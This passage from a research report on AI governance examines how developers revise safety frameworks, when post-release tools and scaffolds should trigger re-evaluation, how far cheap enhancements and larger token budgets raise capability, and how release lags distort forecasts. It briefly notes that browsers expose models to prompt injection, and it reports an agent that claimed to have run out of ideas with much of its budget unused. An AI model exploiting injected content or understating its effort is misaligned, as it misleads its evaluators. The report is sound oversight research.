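| Material changes | Not fully announced | Not mentioned at all |
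|---|---|---|
| All | 64% | 30% |
| Changes to triggers and thresholds | 60% | 18% |
| Changes that weakened, removed or moved a commitment | 70% | 33% |
| Changes that strengthened a commitment | 52% | 30% |

Companies were thus less likely to omit a change to a trigger, but they often described it incompletely. When Anthropic announced version 3.0, it gave the new schedule for Risk Reports but did not mention that it had removed the fourfold compute trigger. The South Korean company Naver had aimed to evaluate its systems every quarter, or sooner if performance increased sixfold. It was more open about its change, stating in a press release that it was replacing the performance-based criterion.

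Across all twelve revisions, 75% of the changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. The table gives a little support to the suspicion that companies hide such changes. Companies rarely failed to mention a change, and did so only slightly more often for weakenings than for strengthenings, but they were less clear about the weakenings.

The 64% figure is also less certain than the 30% figure. A Claude model did the first round of coding, and Zhu then reviewed about a third of the rows individually. No other person coded the documents independently. When two other Claude models coded a sample, their codes matched the study's 94% of the time on whether a company had mentioned a change at all, but often differed on whether the company had announced it fully or only partly.

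The law does little to help readers see what changed. California requires a company that materially modifies its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The EU's Code requires a changelog that explains how and why the framework changed. A company can satisfy both with a general description. Zhu proposes requiring a list of every material change and its direction. A redline, which is a copy with every edit marked, comes close to such a list. When Anthropic moved from version 3.0 to 3.1, its redline marked all five material changes, but its written summaries did not identify two of them. Anthropic published no redline for the move from 2.2 to 3.0, its largest revision, which dropped the compute trigger.

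### The same weights with new tools

Suppose a company releases a frontier model in September 2026, after testing it with a command line and up to one hour of work per task. In November, without changing the weights, the company gives the model a browser, lets it work for up to 20 hours and runs it in a new agent program that divides tasks among several copies.

| Rule | Is a new evaluation due? | Reason |
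|---|---|---|
| EU compute threshold, if another company makes the changes | Not presumed | The changes use no training compute, but the Commission could still find them significant |
| EU compute threshold, if the original developer makes them | No | The threshold does not apply to the original developer |
| EU Code of Practice, as OpenAI applies it | Yes, if the changes materially increase risk | OpenAI judges whether they do |
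| California's SB 53 | Open | The developer's framework has to settle whether new tools can "substantially" modify a model |
| New York's RAISE Act | Not in 2026 | The law takes effect in January 2027 |
| Anthropic's policy, version 2.2 | Only once six months of improvements have accumulated | The compute trigger does not apply without more training |
| Anthropic's policy since version 3.0 | In the next scheduled Risk Report | Reports follow every three to six months |
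| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, 2025 | Yes, if the earlier reports no longer apply | OpenAI judges whether the new features are significant enough |
| Google DeepMind's framework since version 3.0 | Open | The company may update its safety case if it considers this necessary |

None of these rules clearly requires a test before the browser goes live, unless the company decides that the change is big enough. But such changes can matter a great deal. A browser exposes the model to prompt injection, and letting the model work longer on a task can turn failures into successes, as the upgraded Claude Sonnet 3.5's results on OSWorld suggest.

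Companies do sometimes reassess a system because of its tools, as OpenAI did for ChatGPT agent, although that release also involved new training.

The company in the example would have a good reason not to test again if its September tests had already included a browser, long tasks and a similar agent program, because the results would still apply in November. A developer can avoid some repeated testing by evaluating a model with more tools than it plans to release at first.

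### Three proposed triggers

Abraham and Bucknall propose replacing vague terms such as "material change" with three triggers, each with its own duty:

- **Capability:** The developer must fully re-evaluate the system if a change moves its benchmark scores past a set threshold, significantly alters its refusals on a fixed set of safety tests, or introduces a dangerous capability that it did not have before.
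- **Drift:** The developer must update its documentation if the system's answers to a large, fixed set of prompts shift by more than a set amount. One sign of drift is that the system follows a required output format less reliably.
- **Component:** The developer must log the change within a fixed period if it alters a part of the system around the weights, such as the system prompt, safety classifiers, routing, tool access or computing budget.

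In the example, the browser and the longer work budget would set off the component trigger immediately, so outsiders would at least learn about them. The agent program isn't named on Abraham and Bucknall's list, but it would probably count too. The capability trigger would apply only if test results changed, and the component trigger doesn't require anyone to run the tests. The proposal would work better if a major change to tools or computing budget also required a short capability test.

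A full evaluation after every change would be impractical. In autumn 2026, OpenAI added a tool connection to ChatGPT about every six days. Logging each connection would take little effort, and developers could run a short test only on tools that let the model act in new ways, such as by spending money.

Outsiders also need permission to check what companies report. Abraham and Bucknall found that most of the companies they studied restrict benchmarking, so they propose a legal safe harbour for people who test models in good faith for research, auditing or governance. To qualify, testers might have to disclose their methods, have no commercial purpose and notify the developer within a set period.

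### Objections to fixed thresholds

A fixed threshold lets an outsider check whether a company followed the rule, but it also gives the company a target. The company could keep scores steady on the tests that count while the model's behaviour changes in other ways. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less useful once people aim for it. Abraham and Bucknall suggest rotating the tests or giving qualified outsiders secret ones, but accept that this would only reduce the problem.

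Someone also has to choose the thresholds. If the drift threshold is too low, harmless changes in style will create constant paperwork, and if it is too high, a change like GPT-4o's sycophancy could pass unnoticed. Abraham and Bucknall leave this choice open, describing the thresholds in their proposal as illustrative. They expect companies to resist because of the cost, the extra audits and the loss of flexibility. They reply that aviation, medicine and medical devices already have formal rules for reporting and re-testing changes.

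Open-weight models are harder to cover with such rules. A company that runs a model on its own servers can report each change, but the developer of an open-weight model cannot control what others attach to it. Abraham and Bucknall leave this problem for later work.

A compute threshold avoids some of these difficulties because training compute is easier to define than a change in behaviour, but it misses improvements that require little or no training. A recent OpenAI proposal has a similar problem. Its leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman suggested requiring companies to demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to pass a set capability limit, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). OpenAI would base the limits on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, combined with other evaluations.

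Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and does not reflect gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Perplexity would also not reflect any change in the example, because the same weights would predict text as well in November as in September.

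## How much a fixed model can improve

Researchers can measure improvements to a model in training compute, even when the improvements need little or no training. If a new tool raises a model's test score as much as ten times the training compute would have, the tool has a compute-equivalent gain of 10. Davidson and colleagues introduced this measure for post-training enhancements in December 2023. Their estimates range from no gain on some tasks to more than a thousand times the compute on others, though they doubted some of the highest figures. Later experiments have also produced conflicting estimates of how much enhancements help.

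A model counts as fixed here if nobody repeats its original training, even if a little fine-tuning adjusts its weights.

### Compute-equivalent gain

Davidson and colleagues calculate the gain in four steps:

1. Measure the performance p of a model that used training compute C, without the enhancement.
2. Measure the performance p* of a model that used the same compute C, with the enhancement.
3. Estimate C′, the training compute that a model would need to reach p* without the enhancement.
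4. Divide the two amounts of compute. The compute-equivalent gain is C′/C.

The comparison is fair only if the developers used their compute efficiently, balancing model size against the amount of training data. If the larger model without the enhancement was trained on too little data, it performs worse than it could have, and the enhancement looks better than it is.

Toolformer, the research model that learned to use tools, shows how this works. It has 6.7 billion parameters. On tests of factual knowledge, mathematics and dates, it beat GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters and had no tools. Toolformer's base model took about 1.5 × 10²² operations to train, and GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10²³, so

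C′/C > (3.1 × 10²³) / (1.5 × 10²²) ≈ 20.

The result is a lower bound because Toolformer did better than GPT-3, so a model without tools would have needed more compute than GPT-3 to match it.

The fine-tuning took less than 0.1% as much compute as the original training. It ran for 2,000 steps, each on 128 texts of 1,024 tokens, or about 262 million tokens in total. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, which comes to about 10¹⁹ operations here.

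The gain depended heavily on the task. On question answering, Toolformer beat a model with about 7 times its training compute. On translation, it showed no significant improvement (a gain of 1), even though one of its tools was a translator. GPT-3 came from a different developer and was trained on different data, which may explain part of the difference.

Often no published model has the right score for step 3. Davidson and colleagues then assume that scores rise in a straight line with the logarithm of compute. They did this for a better way of training verifiers, which are models that rate candidate solutions to a problem. A verifier that learned from human judgements of every reasoning step raised scores on a mathematics test by 8 percentage points, compared with one that learned only from final answers. A model with about 200 times the training compute had scored 20 points higher on the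 same test. The 8 points are therefore worth

200^(8/20) ≈ 8

times the compute. This kind of estimate is less reliable than a direct comparison, because it rests on two data points and an assumption about what happens between them.

### Five types of enhancement

Davidson and colleagues sorted the enhancements into five types. The table gives one example of each.

| Type | Example | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of original training | Cost of each use |
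|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Toolformer, on facts, mathematics and dates | More than 20 | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Prompting | Asking the model to reason step by step | More than 9 on many tests | None | 10 times higher |
| Scaffolding | LATS, an agent program that explores several courses of action, on a programming test | More than 10 | None | About 80 times higher |
| Choosing between solutions | A verifier picks the best of 100 answers to a mathematics problem | More than 26 | About 0.05% | 200 times higher |
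| Better data | Fine-tuning on programming puzzles that models wrote and a program checked | More than 22 | About 0.04% | Unchanged |

Most of the enhancements reviewed had a gain above 5, and many had a gain above 20. Fine-tuning usually cost less than 1% of the original training, and sometimes less than 0.01%. These cost estimates leave out human labour, which can be the larger expense. For the step-by-step verifier, people had to label 800,000 reasoning steps.

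Some of these gains come from using more compute each time the model is run. For example, a programming model with 300 million parameters beat one with 9 billion when the smaller model generated a million candidate solutions and the larger one generated a thousand. The larger model had taken about 100 times as much compute to train. Paying for a million attempts makes no sense for a chatbot with millions of users, but it could for someone who needs one very valuable answer, including someone who wants to misuse the model.

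Multiplying the gains of several enhancements would overstate their combined effect. The five figures in the table multiply to about a million, which is not a believable improvement for any model. Davidson and colleagues suspected that each further enhancement for the same task brings a smaller gain, but they had too few studies to measure this.

### Why the estimates are uncertain

Davidson and colleagues took their results from papers that introduced new techniques, usually one paper per technique, and ran no experiments themselves. Researchers have reason to choose tests where their own technique does well. The comparison models were also often a poor fit. For example, the estimated gain from step-by-step reasoning came from comparisons with a version of Google's PaLM that had too little training for its size. The estimate was much smaller when they repeated it with newer models.

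A high gain can also mean that extra training barely helps on a particular test. The straight-line method gave a gain of 1.2 million on one mathematics test for cleaner mathematical data combined with majority voting, in which the model submits its most common answer. Davidson and colleagues themselves called some of these figures implausible.

InstructGPT, an OpenAI model trained to follow instructions, had a gain above 3,900. But this gain was measured by whether people preferred its answers, which is what OpenAI had trained it for. It showed little or no improvement on many standard language tests.

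Compute-equivalent gain doesn't work as a measure when an enhancement makes a new kind of task possible. A language model without tools can't run a chemistry experiment or click on a web page, however much compute is used to train it, so there is no C′ to estimate. The additions that users notice most, such as computer use, are therefore the hardest to measure this way.

Each figure marked "more than" is a lower bound only for the comparison behind it, and that bound can be too high if the comparison model was badly trained. Davidson and colleagues concluded that cheap enhancements can improve a model as much as increasing its training compute 10 to 100 times. That fairly summarizes the tests in their sample but is probably too high for a typical task, because enhancements tend to help with a narrow range of tasks, while extra training helps with almost all of them.

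### The safety margin

Because outsiders can improve a model cheaply after release, Davidson and colleagues recommend testing it with the best enhancements available and treating the result as a lower bound. The developer should then leave a safety margin by introducing protective measures before the model reaches the level considered dangerous.

Suppose a developer considers a model dangerous if it completes 50% of a set of tasks, and expects better tools to add up to 15 percentage points before the next test. The developer should then introduce protective measures when the model completes 35%.

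One real example is Anthropic's 2023 policy, which counted a task as passed if the model succeeded in 10% of its attempts, and considered a danger threshold reached if the model passed half of the tasks. The 10% bar makes sense when failed attempts have few consequences, because a model with a 10% chance of success on each attempt has a 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts.

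The margin can be smaller if the developer watches how customers use the model and can block dangerous enhancements, which isn't possible with open weights.

Davidson and colleagues did not say how large the margin should be. METR, one of the groups that tested GPT-4o, had also proposed a margin in its example evaluation protocol. METR wanted it to cover improvements by the developer before the next test and by reckless or malicious outsiders, especially if someone stole the weights. In March 2024 METR published an experiment meant to estimate the size of these improvements.

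### METR's experiment with GPT-4

METR gave agents 195 tasks from 12 groups. The tasks included building a small web server, repairing a faulty server, training a simple image classifier and answering hard science questions using web search. None of the tasks had been used to develop the agents.

To separate the effect of OpenAI's training from that of the surrounding program, METR changed one at a time. It first ran a basic scaffold, which could only execute commands and Python programs, with three versions of GPT-4: the raw model after pre-training, the release of March 2023 and the update of June 2023. It then kept the June version and improved the scaffold in three stages:

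- It switched to OpenAI's own format for chats and tool requests.
- It added tools for browsing, editing files, viewing images and structured reasoning, and adjusted the prompts.
- It had the model propose eight actions at every step, and a second model pick the best one. METR had trained the second model on 8,947 human ratings of actions.

With the basic scaffold, the success rate rose from 5% for the raw model to 30% for the June update. METR gives the increase as 26 percentage points, presumably because it rounded the two rates. The increase was about as large as the difference between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 with the best scaffold. METR's own improvements then raised the rate to 38%, but this further increase was not statistically significant.

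GPT-4 gained less than 26 points after release, because that figure is measured from the raw model, which the public never used. Some of the gain came from training that OpenAI had finished before March 2023. METR also spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw model, so better prompts might have narrowed the gap.

The 8-point gain is uncertain because each of the two success rates has a margin of error of about 6 points. If the errors were independent, the true gain could be anywhere from zero to about 16 points. METR had good reasons to expect that a determined group could achieve a larger gain. It could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's API, which offered a limited kind of training, and it did not try several obvious techniques. Dangerous tasks may also be further from what OpenAI had already trained the model to do, which would leave more room for improvement.

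METR tentatively concluded that it is hard to improve an agent dramatically once someone has competently fine-tuned its model for this kind of work. The experiment also showed that a scaffold can easily make an agent worse. Two popular open-source agent programs, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct, did noticeably worse than METR's basic scaffold with the same model.

The results suggest that a test of a raw or barely tuned model is a poor guide to the finished model's abilities. The safety margin could be much smaller for a well-tuned model, but the experiment can't rule out a 16-point gain, so it is a weak basis for choosing a small margin.

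### Claude Code and Codex compared with METR's scaffolds

By 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had built elaborate scaffolds for programming, called Claude Code and Codex, and tuned them for their own models. METR was still using two general scaffolds, ReAct and Triframe. ReAct is a simple loop in which the model acts, receives the result and acts again. In Triframe, one copy of the model gives advice before each step, several others propose actions, and more copies rate the proposals.

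Some readers suspected that METR was underestimating the models by using these simpler programs. In February 2026 METR compared Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code with the same model in ReAct, and GPT-5 in Codex with the same model in Triframe. It measured the time horizon of each combination, which is how long a task takes a human when the agent completes tasks of that length half the time.

Neither commercial scaffold clearly outperformed the one it was compared with. METR tested this by recalculating the time horizons on repeated random samples of its results (bootstrapping). Claude Code had a longer time horizon than ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, about what chance alone would produce. Codex had a longer one than Triframe in only 14.5%, so Triframe was probably a little better, but the difference was not statistically significant.

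The token budget doesn't seem to explain the result for Claude. METR first gave Opus 4.5 a budget of 8 million tokens in both scaffolds. Raising the budget to 32 million in Claude Code barely changed the time horizon.

The commercial scaffolds may have been at a disadvantage because their makers designed them for work with a person. GPT-5 in Codex often ended by offering to do more, though there was no user to reply. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code sometimes stuck to a four-step plan when it should have abandoned it. METR also thought that small changes to its setup could have moderately improved the results, and that GPT-5-Codex, the version of the model made for Codex, might have done better in that scaffold than plain GPT-5.

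This is good evidence that a poor choice of scaffold did not make METR's measurements for these two models far too low. It is weaker evidence that scaffolds don't matter, since all four scaffolds were competent programs with similar basic tools.

### Studies that found large scaffold effects

Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, found much larger differences four months later. GAIA is a set of tasks for general assistants that involve searching the web, reading files and reasoning in several steps. Starace ran five models on 139 questions from its two easier levels, three times each, in three scaffolds:

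- **ReAct:** one agent alternates between thinking and acting.
- **Planner-actor-rater:** the model plays three roles, dividing up the task, carrying out the parts and reviewing the progress.
- **Planner-then-executor:** the model writes a full plan without tools, then starts afresh and carries it out.

The table shows the difference, in percentage points, between each model's scores with its best and worst scaffolds. A software fault made some Claude runs fail. The first two columns leave out the affected runs, and the last column counts failed runs as wrong answers.

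| Model | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 2, with failed runs counted as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 | 26 | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 22 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 28 | 14 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 6 | 17 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 6 | 6 |

The difference is largest for Opus on Level 2, where it scored 56% with ReAct and 84% with a planner, actor and rater. Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffold. This was true of the Claude models on Level 1, but on Level 2 the strongest model had the largest gap.

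The 28-point gap may be overstated. It shrinks to 14 points if failed runs count as wrong, and the runs that failed may not have been typical. ReAct also had a full web browser instead of a search tool, and it had no text editor. The other two scaffolds shared the same tools and improved Opus's results by similar amounts, so the tools may explain much of the gap. The difference between the best and worst of three results can never be negative, so chance alone would produce some gap. Chance may account for nearly all of the 4 to 6 points for GPT-5.5.

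The results for Haiku, the smallest model, are better evidence that structure matters. On Level 1, it did clearly worse when it had to plan everything in advance than when it could review its work, even though it had the same tools. Starace turned off the models' built-in reasoning to save money, and a scaffold that makes a model plan may help more when the model isn't already planning in its own reasoning.

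*Just a Wrapper?*, by Gundlach, Brown and colleagues, analysed a larger but less controlled set of results, covering 18 models on eight sets of tasks. The data came from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which publishes the accuracy and cost of AI agents. Most tasks had results for one general scaffold and at least one designed for that kind of task.

In the most extreme cases, switching to a specialist scaffold gave the same accuracy at about a hundredth of the running cost. By one estimate, AI progress lowers the price of a given level of performance roughly tenfold per year, so this saving would equal about two years of progress. A hundredfold saving doesn't mean that the scaffold made the model a hundred times more capable, or that it had a compute-equivalent gain of 100.

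Gundlach and colleagues also found that the choice of scaffold explained more of the variation in scores than the choice of model, after accounting for cost and type of task. But most scaffolds appear on only one set of tasks, so their effect is hard to separate from the difficulty of the tasks. They warn that their results depend on the general scaffold they used for comparison, and that the specialist scaffolds may be too closely fitted to their tests.

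The effect also varied between models. On GAIA, switching scaffolds raised some models' scores and lowered others'. Any two models kept the same order only about 58% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. A scaffold's benefit therefore can't be summarized by a single number that applies to every model.

A third experiment, from June 2026, tested an agent on tasks where it has to keep improving its own work. Researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6 to write instructions for generating poems that a hidden judge would like. The agent could learn the judge's taste only by submitting samples for scoring, and it had a limited number of scores. Two changes together roughly doubled its results. One was a prompt saying that near-perfect results were possible and giving general advice on how to search for them. The other was replacing the agent with a fresh copy whenever it submitted an answer,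 and passing on its files and a summary.

Telling the agent to work harder was less successful. In 13 of 15 runs with such an instruction, it eventually claimed to have run out of useful ideas, with more than half of its scores left on average. The successful prompt also included the fact that a good solution exists, which people working on a real problem often don't know. The doubling may therefore be hard to repeat outside the laboratory.

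The UK institute AISI found a more modest gain in tests of hacking skills. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, staff spent two weeks improving a scaffold for one leading model. They changed the scaffold's command-line tool, prompts and the way it handled long tasks. The success rate rose by nearly 10 percentage points. The new scaffold also needed only about 13% as many tokens to reach a success rate of 25%.

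This is close to the 8 points that METR gained in 2024, though the tasks and models were different. The figure is also useful for setting a safety margin, because it shows how much a competent team can improve a model in two weeks without changing its weights. AISI's report is unclear about whether the team measured the gain on the same tasks it had used to develop the scaffold. If it did, the gain on new tasks could be smaller.

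### The baseline

These studies disagree partly because they compare different things. Giving a bare model its first working scaffold helps far more than replacing one good scaffold with another, which may not help at all. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports that on WebArena, a set of tasks on realistic websites, the gap between GPT-4o alone and GPT-4o with a browser scaffold can exceed 40%. METR's 2026 comparison started from scaffolds it had used and refined for some time, so there was less left to gain.

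A scaffold, often called a harness, can look poor when the problem is its connection to the test. *Doc2Harness* (2026) cites a comparison on software tasks in which the choice of harness changed scores by 27.4 percentage points, almost as much as the choice of model, which changed them by 29.4. But *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) points out that, in the same comparison, replacing a minimal connection to the test with a complete one raised one harness's score from 19.1% to 73.4%.

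Many comparisons also run each combination of model and harness only once, so they can't separate a real difference from luck. *What Does a Harness Buy?* tested seven models in three harnesses and repeated the runs. On a set of hard tasks, each harness was the best for at least one model, but there was no difference between the harnesses when averaged over all seven models. This fits METR's result from February better than it fits Starace's.

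### The test

Scaffolds help most when the agent can check its own work. In programming, it can run the code, read the error message and try again, and a good scaffold makes full use of this. A medical question may allow no such check. The effect varies even among agent tests. On Terminal-Bench, where agents work through a command line, *Position* (2026) reports that results for Claude Opus 4.6 differ by 20 percentage points or more between harnesses. On Agents' Last Exam, *What Does a Harness Buy?* reports a spread of only 4.9 points between five harnesses, compared with 16.8 points between twelve models.

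The Terminal-Bench figures come from a public leaderboard where developers submit their own results. Developers can tune a harness for those tasks to rank higher, so the spread in scores probably reflects differences in the teams' effort more than what a typical customer would gain by switching harnesses.

### The model generation

Newer models need less help with some things. On SWE-bench, a test made of real software problems, AISI compared the best model in a simple scaffold with the best agent that anyone had built. The advantage of the better scaffolds peaked at almost 40% in late 2024 and has since shrunk. One explanation is that developers now train models to do what scaffolds used to make them do, such as reasoning step by step and correcting mistakes. Other explanations AISI mentions are that the best agents are running out of problems to solve on this test, or that scaffold builders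 need time to catch up with new models.

Starace's results for Opus show that the trend isn't universal. A stronger model can make better use of a complicated scaffold because it writes better plans and judges its own work more accurately. Davidson and colleagues reported in 2023 that larger models gained more from step-by-step reasoning and that small versions of Toolformer struggled to learn to use tools. Gains probably shrink as models get stronger when the scaffold supplies a skill the model lacks, and grow when it uses a skill the model already has.

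### The budget for each attempt

The amount of computation an agent may use can matter more than the scaffold. In METR's 2024 experiment, the agents had stopped improving by the time they reached their limit of 500,000 tokens per task. Newer models keep improving far beyond that. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that models from November 2025 and later could make good use of 10 to 50 times the usual budget. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when AISI raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

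AISI found that the success rate rises roughly with the logarithm of the budget. Each doubling adds about the same number of percentage points, so each equal gain costs twice as much as the one before. Even so, an attempt with a limit of 50 million tokens cost only about $10 on average and never more than $60.

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested how far this applies outside hacking. They gave six models from OpenAI and Anthropic 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt on tests of programming, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge. All six used the same simple scaffold. A model could submit up to 999 answers, and when a conversation grew too long, it summarised the earlier part and continued.

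Larger token budgets helped a great deal with command-line tasks, advanced mathematics and expert questions, but much less elsewhere. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* reports a gain of about 25% on the programming tests from raising the budget from one million to ten million tokens. On the medical test, all the models stopped improving within the usual budget. With the same weights, one recent model's time horizon grew sixfold, from about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens to about four hours with 50 million, a far larger difference than METR found between any two scaffolds.

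Some of these gains depend on feedback that real users may not have. McFadyen and colleagues ran each test both with and without telling the model after every submission whether its answer was right. The feedback mattered most for expert questions and one of the programming tests. Such feedback is realistic for hacking, because a hacker usually finds out whether an attack has worked. But someone who asks a hard scientific question usually can't tell the model whether its answer is right.

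Larger token budgets and newer models also strengthen each other's effects, so it is easy to credit one with gains that came from the other. AISI measured the two effects separately on the 32-step simulated attack that it later used to test Claude Mythos Preview. With the budget fixed at 10 million tokens, the average number of completed steps rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6. Raising the budget to 100 million tokens brought gains of up to 59%, and AISI saw no sign of levelling off. An operator could get this improvement without technical skill by paying for more tokens.

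## What the pace implies for forecasts

Added abilities have reached their first users 26 to 316 days after the starting event. This variation matters for forecasts because a trend line based on release dates partly reflects when companies chose to release.

In the table, first access is the day the first members of the public got the ability. General access is the day it opened to most paying customers of the product, or to all developers. Where these two dates differ, the table gives the lag to each.

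| Ability | Starting event | First access | General access | Days | Route |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image input, LLaMA | Release, 24 February 2023 | 17 April 2023 | Same day | 52 | New part, added by outsiders |
| Web browsing, GPT-4 | Release, 14 March 2023 | 12 May 2023 | Same day | 59 | Tool |
| Running Python programs, GPT-4 | Release, 14 March 2023 | 6 July 2023 | Same day | 114 | Tool |
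| Image input, GPT-4 | Release, 14 March 2023 | 18 July 2023 | 25 September 2023 | 126 and 195 | Withheld ability |
| Speech, GPT-4o | Release, 13 May 2024 | 30 July 2024 | 24 September 2024 | 78 and 134 | Withheld ability |
| Live video, GPT-4o | Release, 13 May 2024 | 12 December 2024 | Same day | 213 | Withheld ability |
| Image output, GPT-4o | Release, 13 May 2024 | 25 March 2025 | Same day | 316 | Withheld ability, improved before release |
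| Computer use, Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Release, 20 June 2024 | 22 October 2024 | Same day, in beta | 124 | New weights and a tool |
| Image input, Llama 3.1 | Release, 23 July 2024 | 25 September 2024 | Same day, outside the EU | 64 | New part |
| Image input, Claude Haiku 3.5 | Release, 4 November 2024 | 24 February 2025 | Same day | 112 | Unknown |
| Image output, Gemini 2.0 Flash | Access for testers, December 2024 | 12 March 2025 | Same day, as an experiment | 71 to 101 | Withheld ability |
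| Dots, GPT-6 Astra | Release, 3 September 2026 | 29 September 2026 | 2 December 2026 | 26 and 90 | Tools and a program around the model |
| Audio uploads, ChatGPT with GPT-6 | Release, 3 September 2026 | 6 October 2026 | Same day | 33 | Unknown |
| Parallel agents, GPT-6 Pro | Release, 3 September 2026 | 16 October 2026 | Same day | 43 | More computation |
| Web search and file reading, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Release, 10 September 2026 | 13 November 2026 | Same day | 64 | Tools |
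| Advanced security functions, GPT-6 Astra | Release, 3 September 2026 | Not open to subscribers by 2 December 2026 | | More than 90 | Withheld ability |

OpenAI took longest to release abilities that its models already had. Image input, speech, live video and image output took 78 to 316 days to reach their first users, while abilities that came from tools or from a better program around the model took 26 to 114 days. Companies probably held back the abilities that were riskiest or most expensive to run. Engineering difficulty is a less likely explanation, since a company that has trained an ability into a model has already done much of the hard work.

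The intervals also end at different kinds of release. LLaMA's 52 days ended with a research prototype, while GPT-4o's 316 days ended with the default image generator in a product with hundreds of millions of users.

### Why the cases don't show a trend

The median wait for first access is about 87 days for starting events in 2023, 112 for those in 2024 and 38 for those in 2026. Most of the apparent sharp acceleration after 2024 could come from how the sample arose.

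The 2026 models have had little time to show long lags, a problem statisticians call censoring. GPT-6 Astra had been out for 90 days on 2 December, so none of its completed lags could be longer than that. GPT-4o's speech arrived on day 78, but its live video and image output arrived after day 90, so a count made at 90 days would have missed them. Astra's security functions may also have a long lag, but they can't raise the median until subscribers get them.

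The kind of ability added after release also changed. Astra launched with image input, web search and computer use, so the table omits these lags of zero. The abilities left to add in 2026 were mostly tools and products. GPT-4 had received one of those, web browsing, 59 days after its release in 2023.

The cases are also not independent. Three families of OpenAI models account for nine of the fifteen completed lags, so one company's chip supply or publicity schedule affects most of the sample. Announced additions are also easier to find than unannounced ones. Measuring a trend would require listing the abilities of many models in advance, including abilities present at launch and those never added, and following every model for the same length of time.

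### How a lag moves a trend line

Many measures of AI grow exponentially. METR's time horizon is the best-known example. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) put its doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. (Redwood is a non-profit that studies AI safety.)

If a level doubles every d months and a chart dates it L months late, the level on the chart is too low by a factor of

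2^(L/d).

ChatGPT's subscribers waited 195 days, or about 6.4 months, for image input. A doubling time of four months, slightly faster than Redwood's figure for 2025, implies growth by a factor of 2^(6.4/4), or about 3, over that wait. A doubling time of seven months, close to the historical rate, implies a factor of about 1.9.

| Lag | Error with a four-month doubling time | Error with a seven-month doubling time |
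|---|---|---|
| 52 days | 1.3 times | 1.2 times |
| 134 days | 2.1 times | 1.5 times |
| 195 days | 3.0 times | 1.9 times |
| 316 days | 6.0 times | 2.8 times |

Suppose a company finishes a model that can do one-hour tasks and releases it 195 days later. On the faster trend, the company's newest internal model can do three-hour tasks by then, while a chart of public releases still shows one hour.

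A constant lag shifts the whole curve to the right without changing its slope. Forecasters can ignore the lag if they want to know when the public will get an ability, but they have to subtract it to work out what exists inside the companies.

If the lag between when a company finishes work and when the public sees it shrinks, the curve of public progress gets steeper. Suppose the lag falls from twelve months to three over two years of work. Work finished in month 0 appears in month 12, and work finished in month 24 appears in month 27. The public sees 24 months of work in 15 months, so progress looks 1.6 times as fast as it was. A true doubling time of 210 days would look like about 131 days.

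That is very close to Redwood's 135 days for 2025. But a shorter lag would explain the whole speed-up only if it had fallen by nine months, and OpenAI released GPT-4 about seven months after its training ended. If that lag shrank from seven months to one over two years, progress would look 24/18, or 1.3, times as fast. The effect also stops once the lag can't fall any further.

Redwood Research notes that the 2025 data also fit a one-time bump at the release of OpenAI's o3, with progress closer to the historical rate afterwards. A sudden cut in the lag would produce this pattern, because several months of progress would arrive at once. A real jump in ability would too, and release dates alone aren't enough to distinguish the two.

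### Are the lags shrinking?

Some evidence suggests that companies now spend less time between finishing a model and releasing it. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* cites a Financial Times report that testers had six months with GPT-4 but only days with o3. However, OpenAI's system card for o3 lists 15 days for METR's work, and METR described it as three weeks.

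*Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, compiled by miclchen, lists outside testers' access to models, based on research by a Claude model with spot checks by hand. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts for GPT-4 about seven months before launch, and red teamers had GPT-4o for roughly two and a half months before launch. Later windows are much shorter but show no clear trend: six days for METR with o1-preview in 2024, four weeks with GPT-5 in 2025, and three working days for the UK institute with Claude Opus 4.6 in 2026. On this evidence, most of the fall had happened by late 2024. The testing window is only part of the lag before release, since a company can keep a finished model for months before giving outside testers access.

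The lag could grow again for the abilities that matter most to forecasters. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half of the 20 interviewees who clearly addressed the question expected companies to reserve models that can do AI research for internal use, and only 20% expected public release. Some thought commercial pressure, leaks and a culture of boasting would make secrecy less likely. The sample is small, but Astra's security functions already fit the expectation of internal use. If companies hold back their strongest systems for longer, public trend lines will flatten while internal progress continues at the same rate.

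A forecaster can reduce these errors by keeping several dates for each model. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) proposes four: announcement, hosted access, release of the weights, and the day when a particular kind of user can run the model. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, announced its model Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, opened hosted access the same day and released the weights eleven days later. Moonshot recommends running them on at least 64 accelerator chips, so the fourth date may come much later for a small laboratory. Added abilities would need their own dates, because GPT-4's text and image abilities became available on different days.

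### More frequent releases

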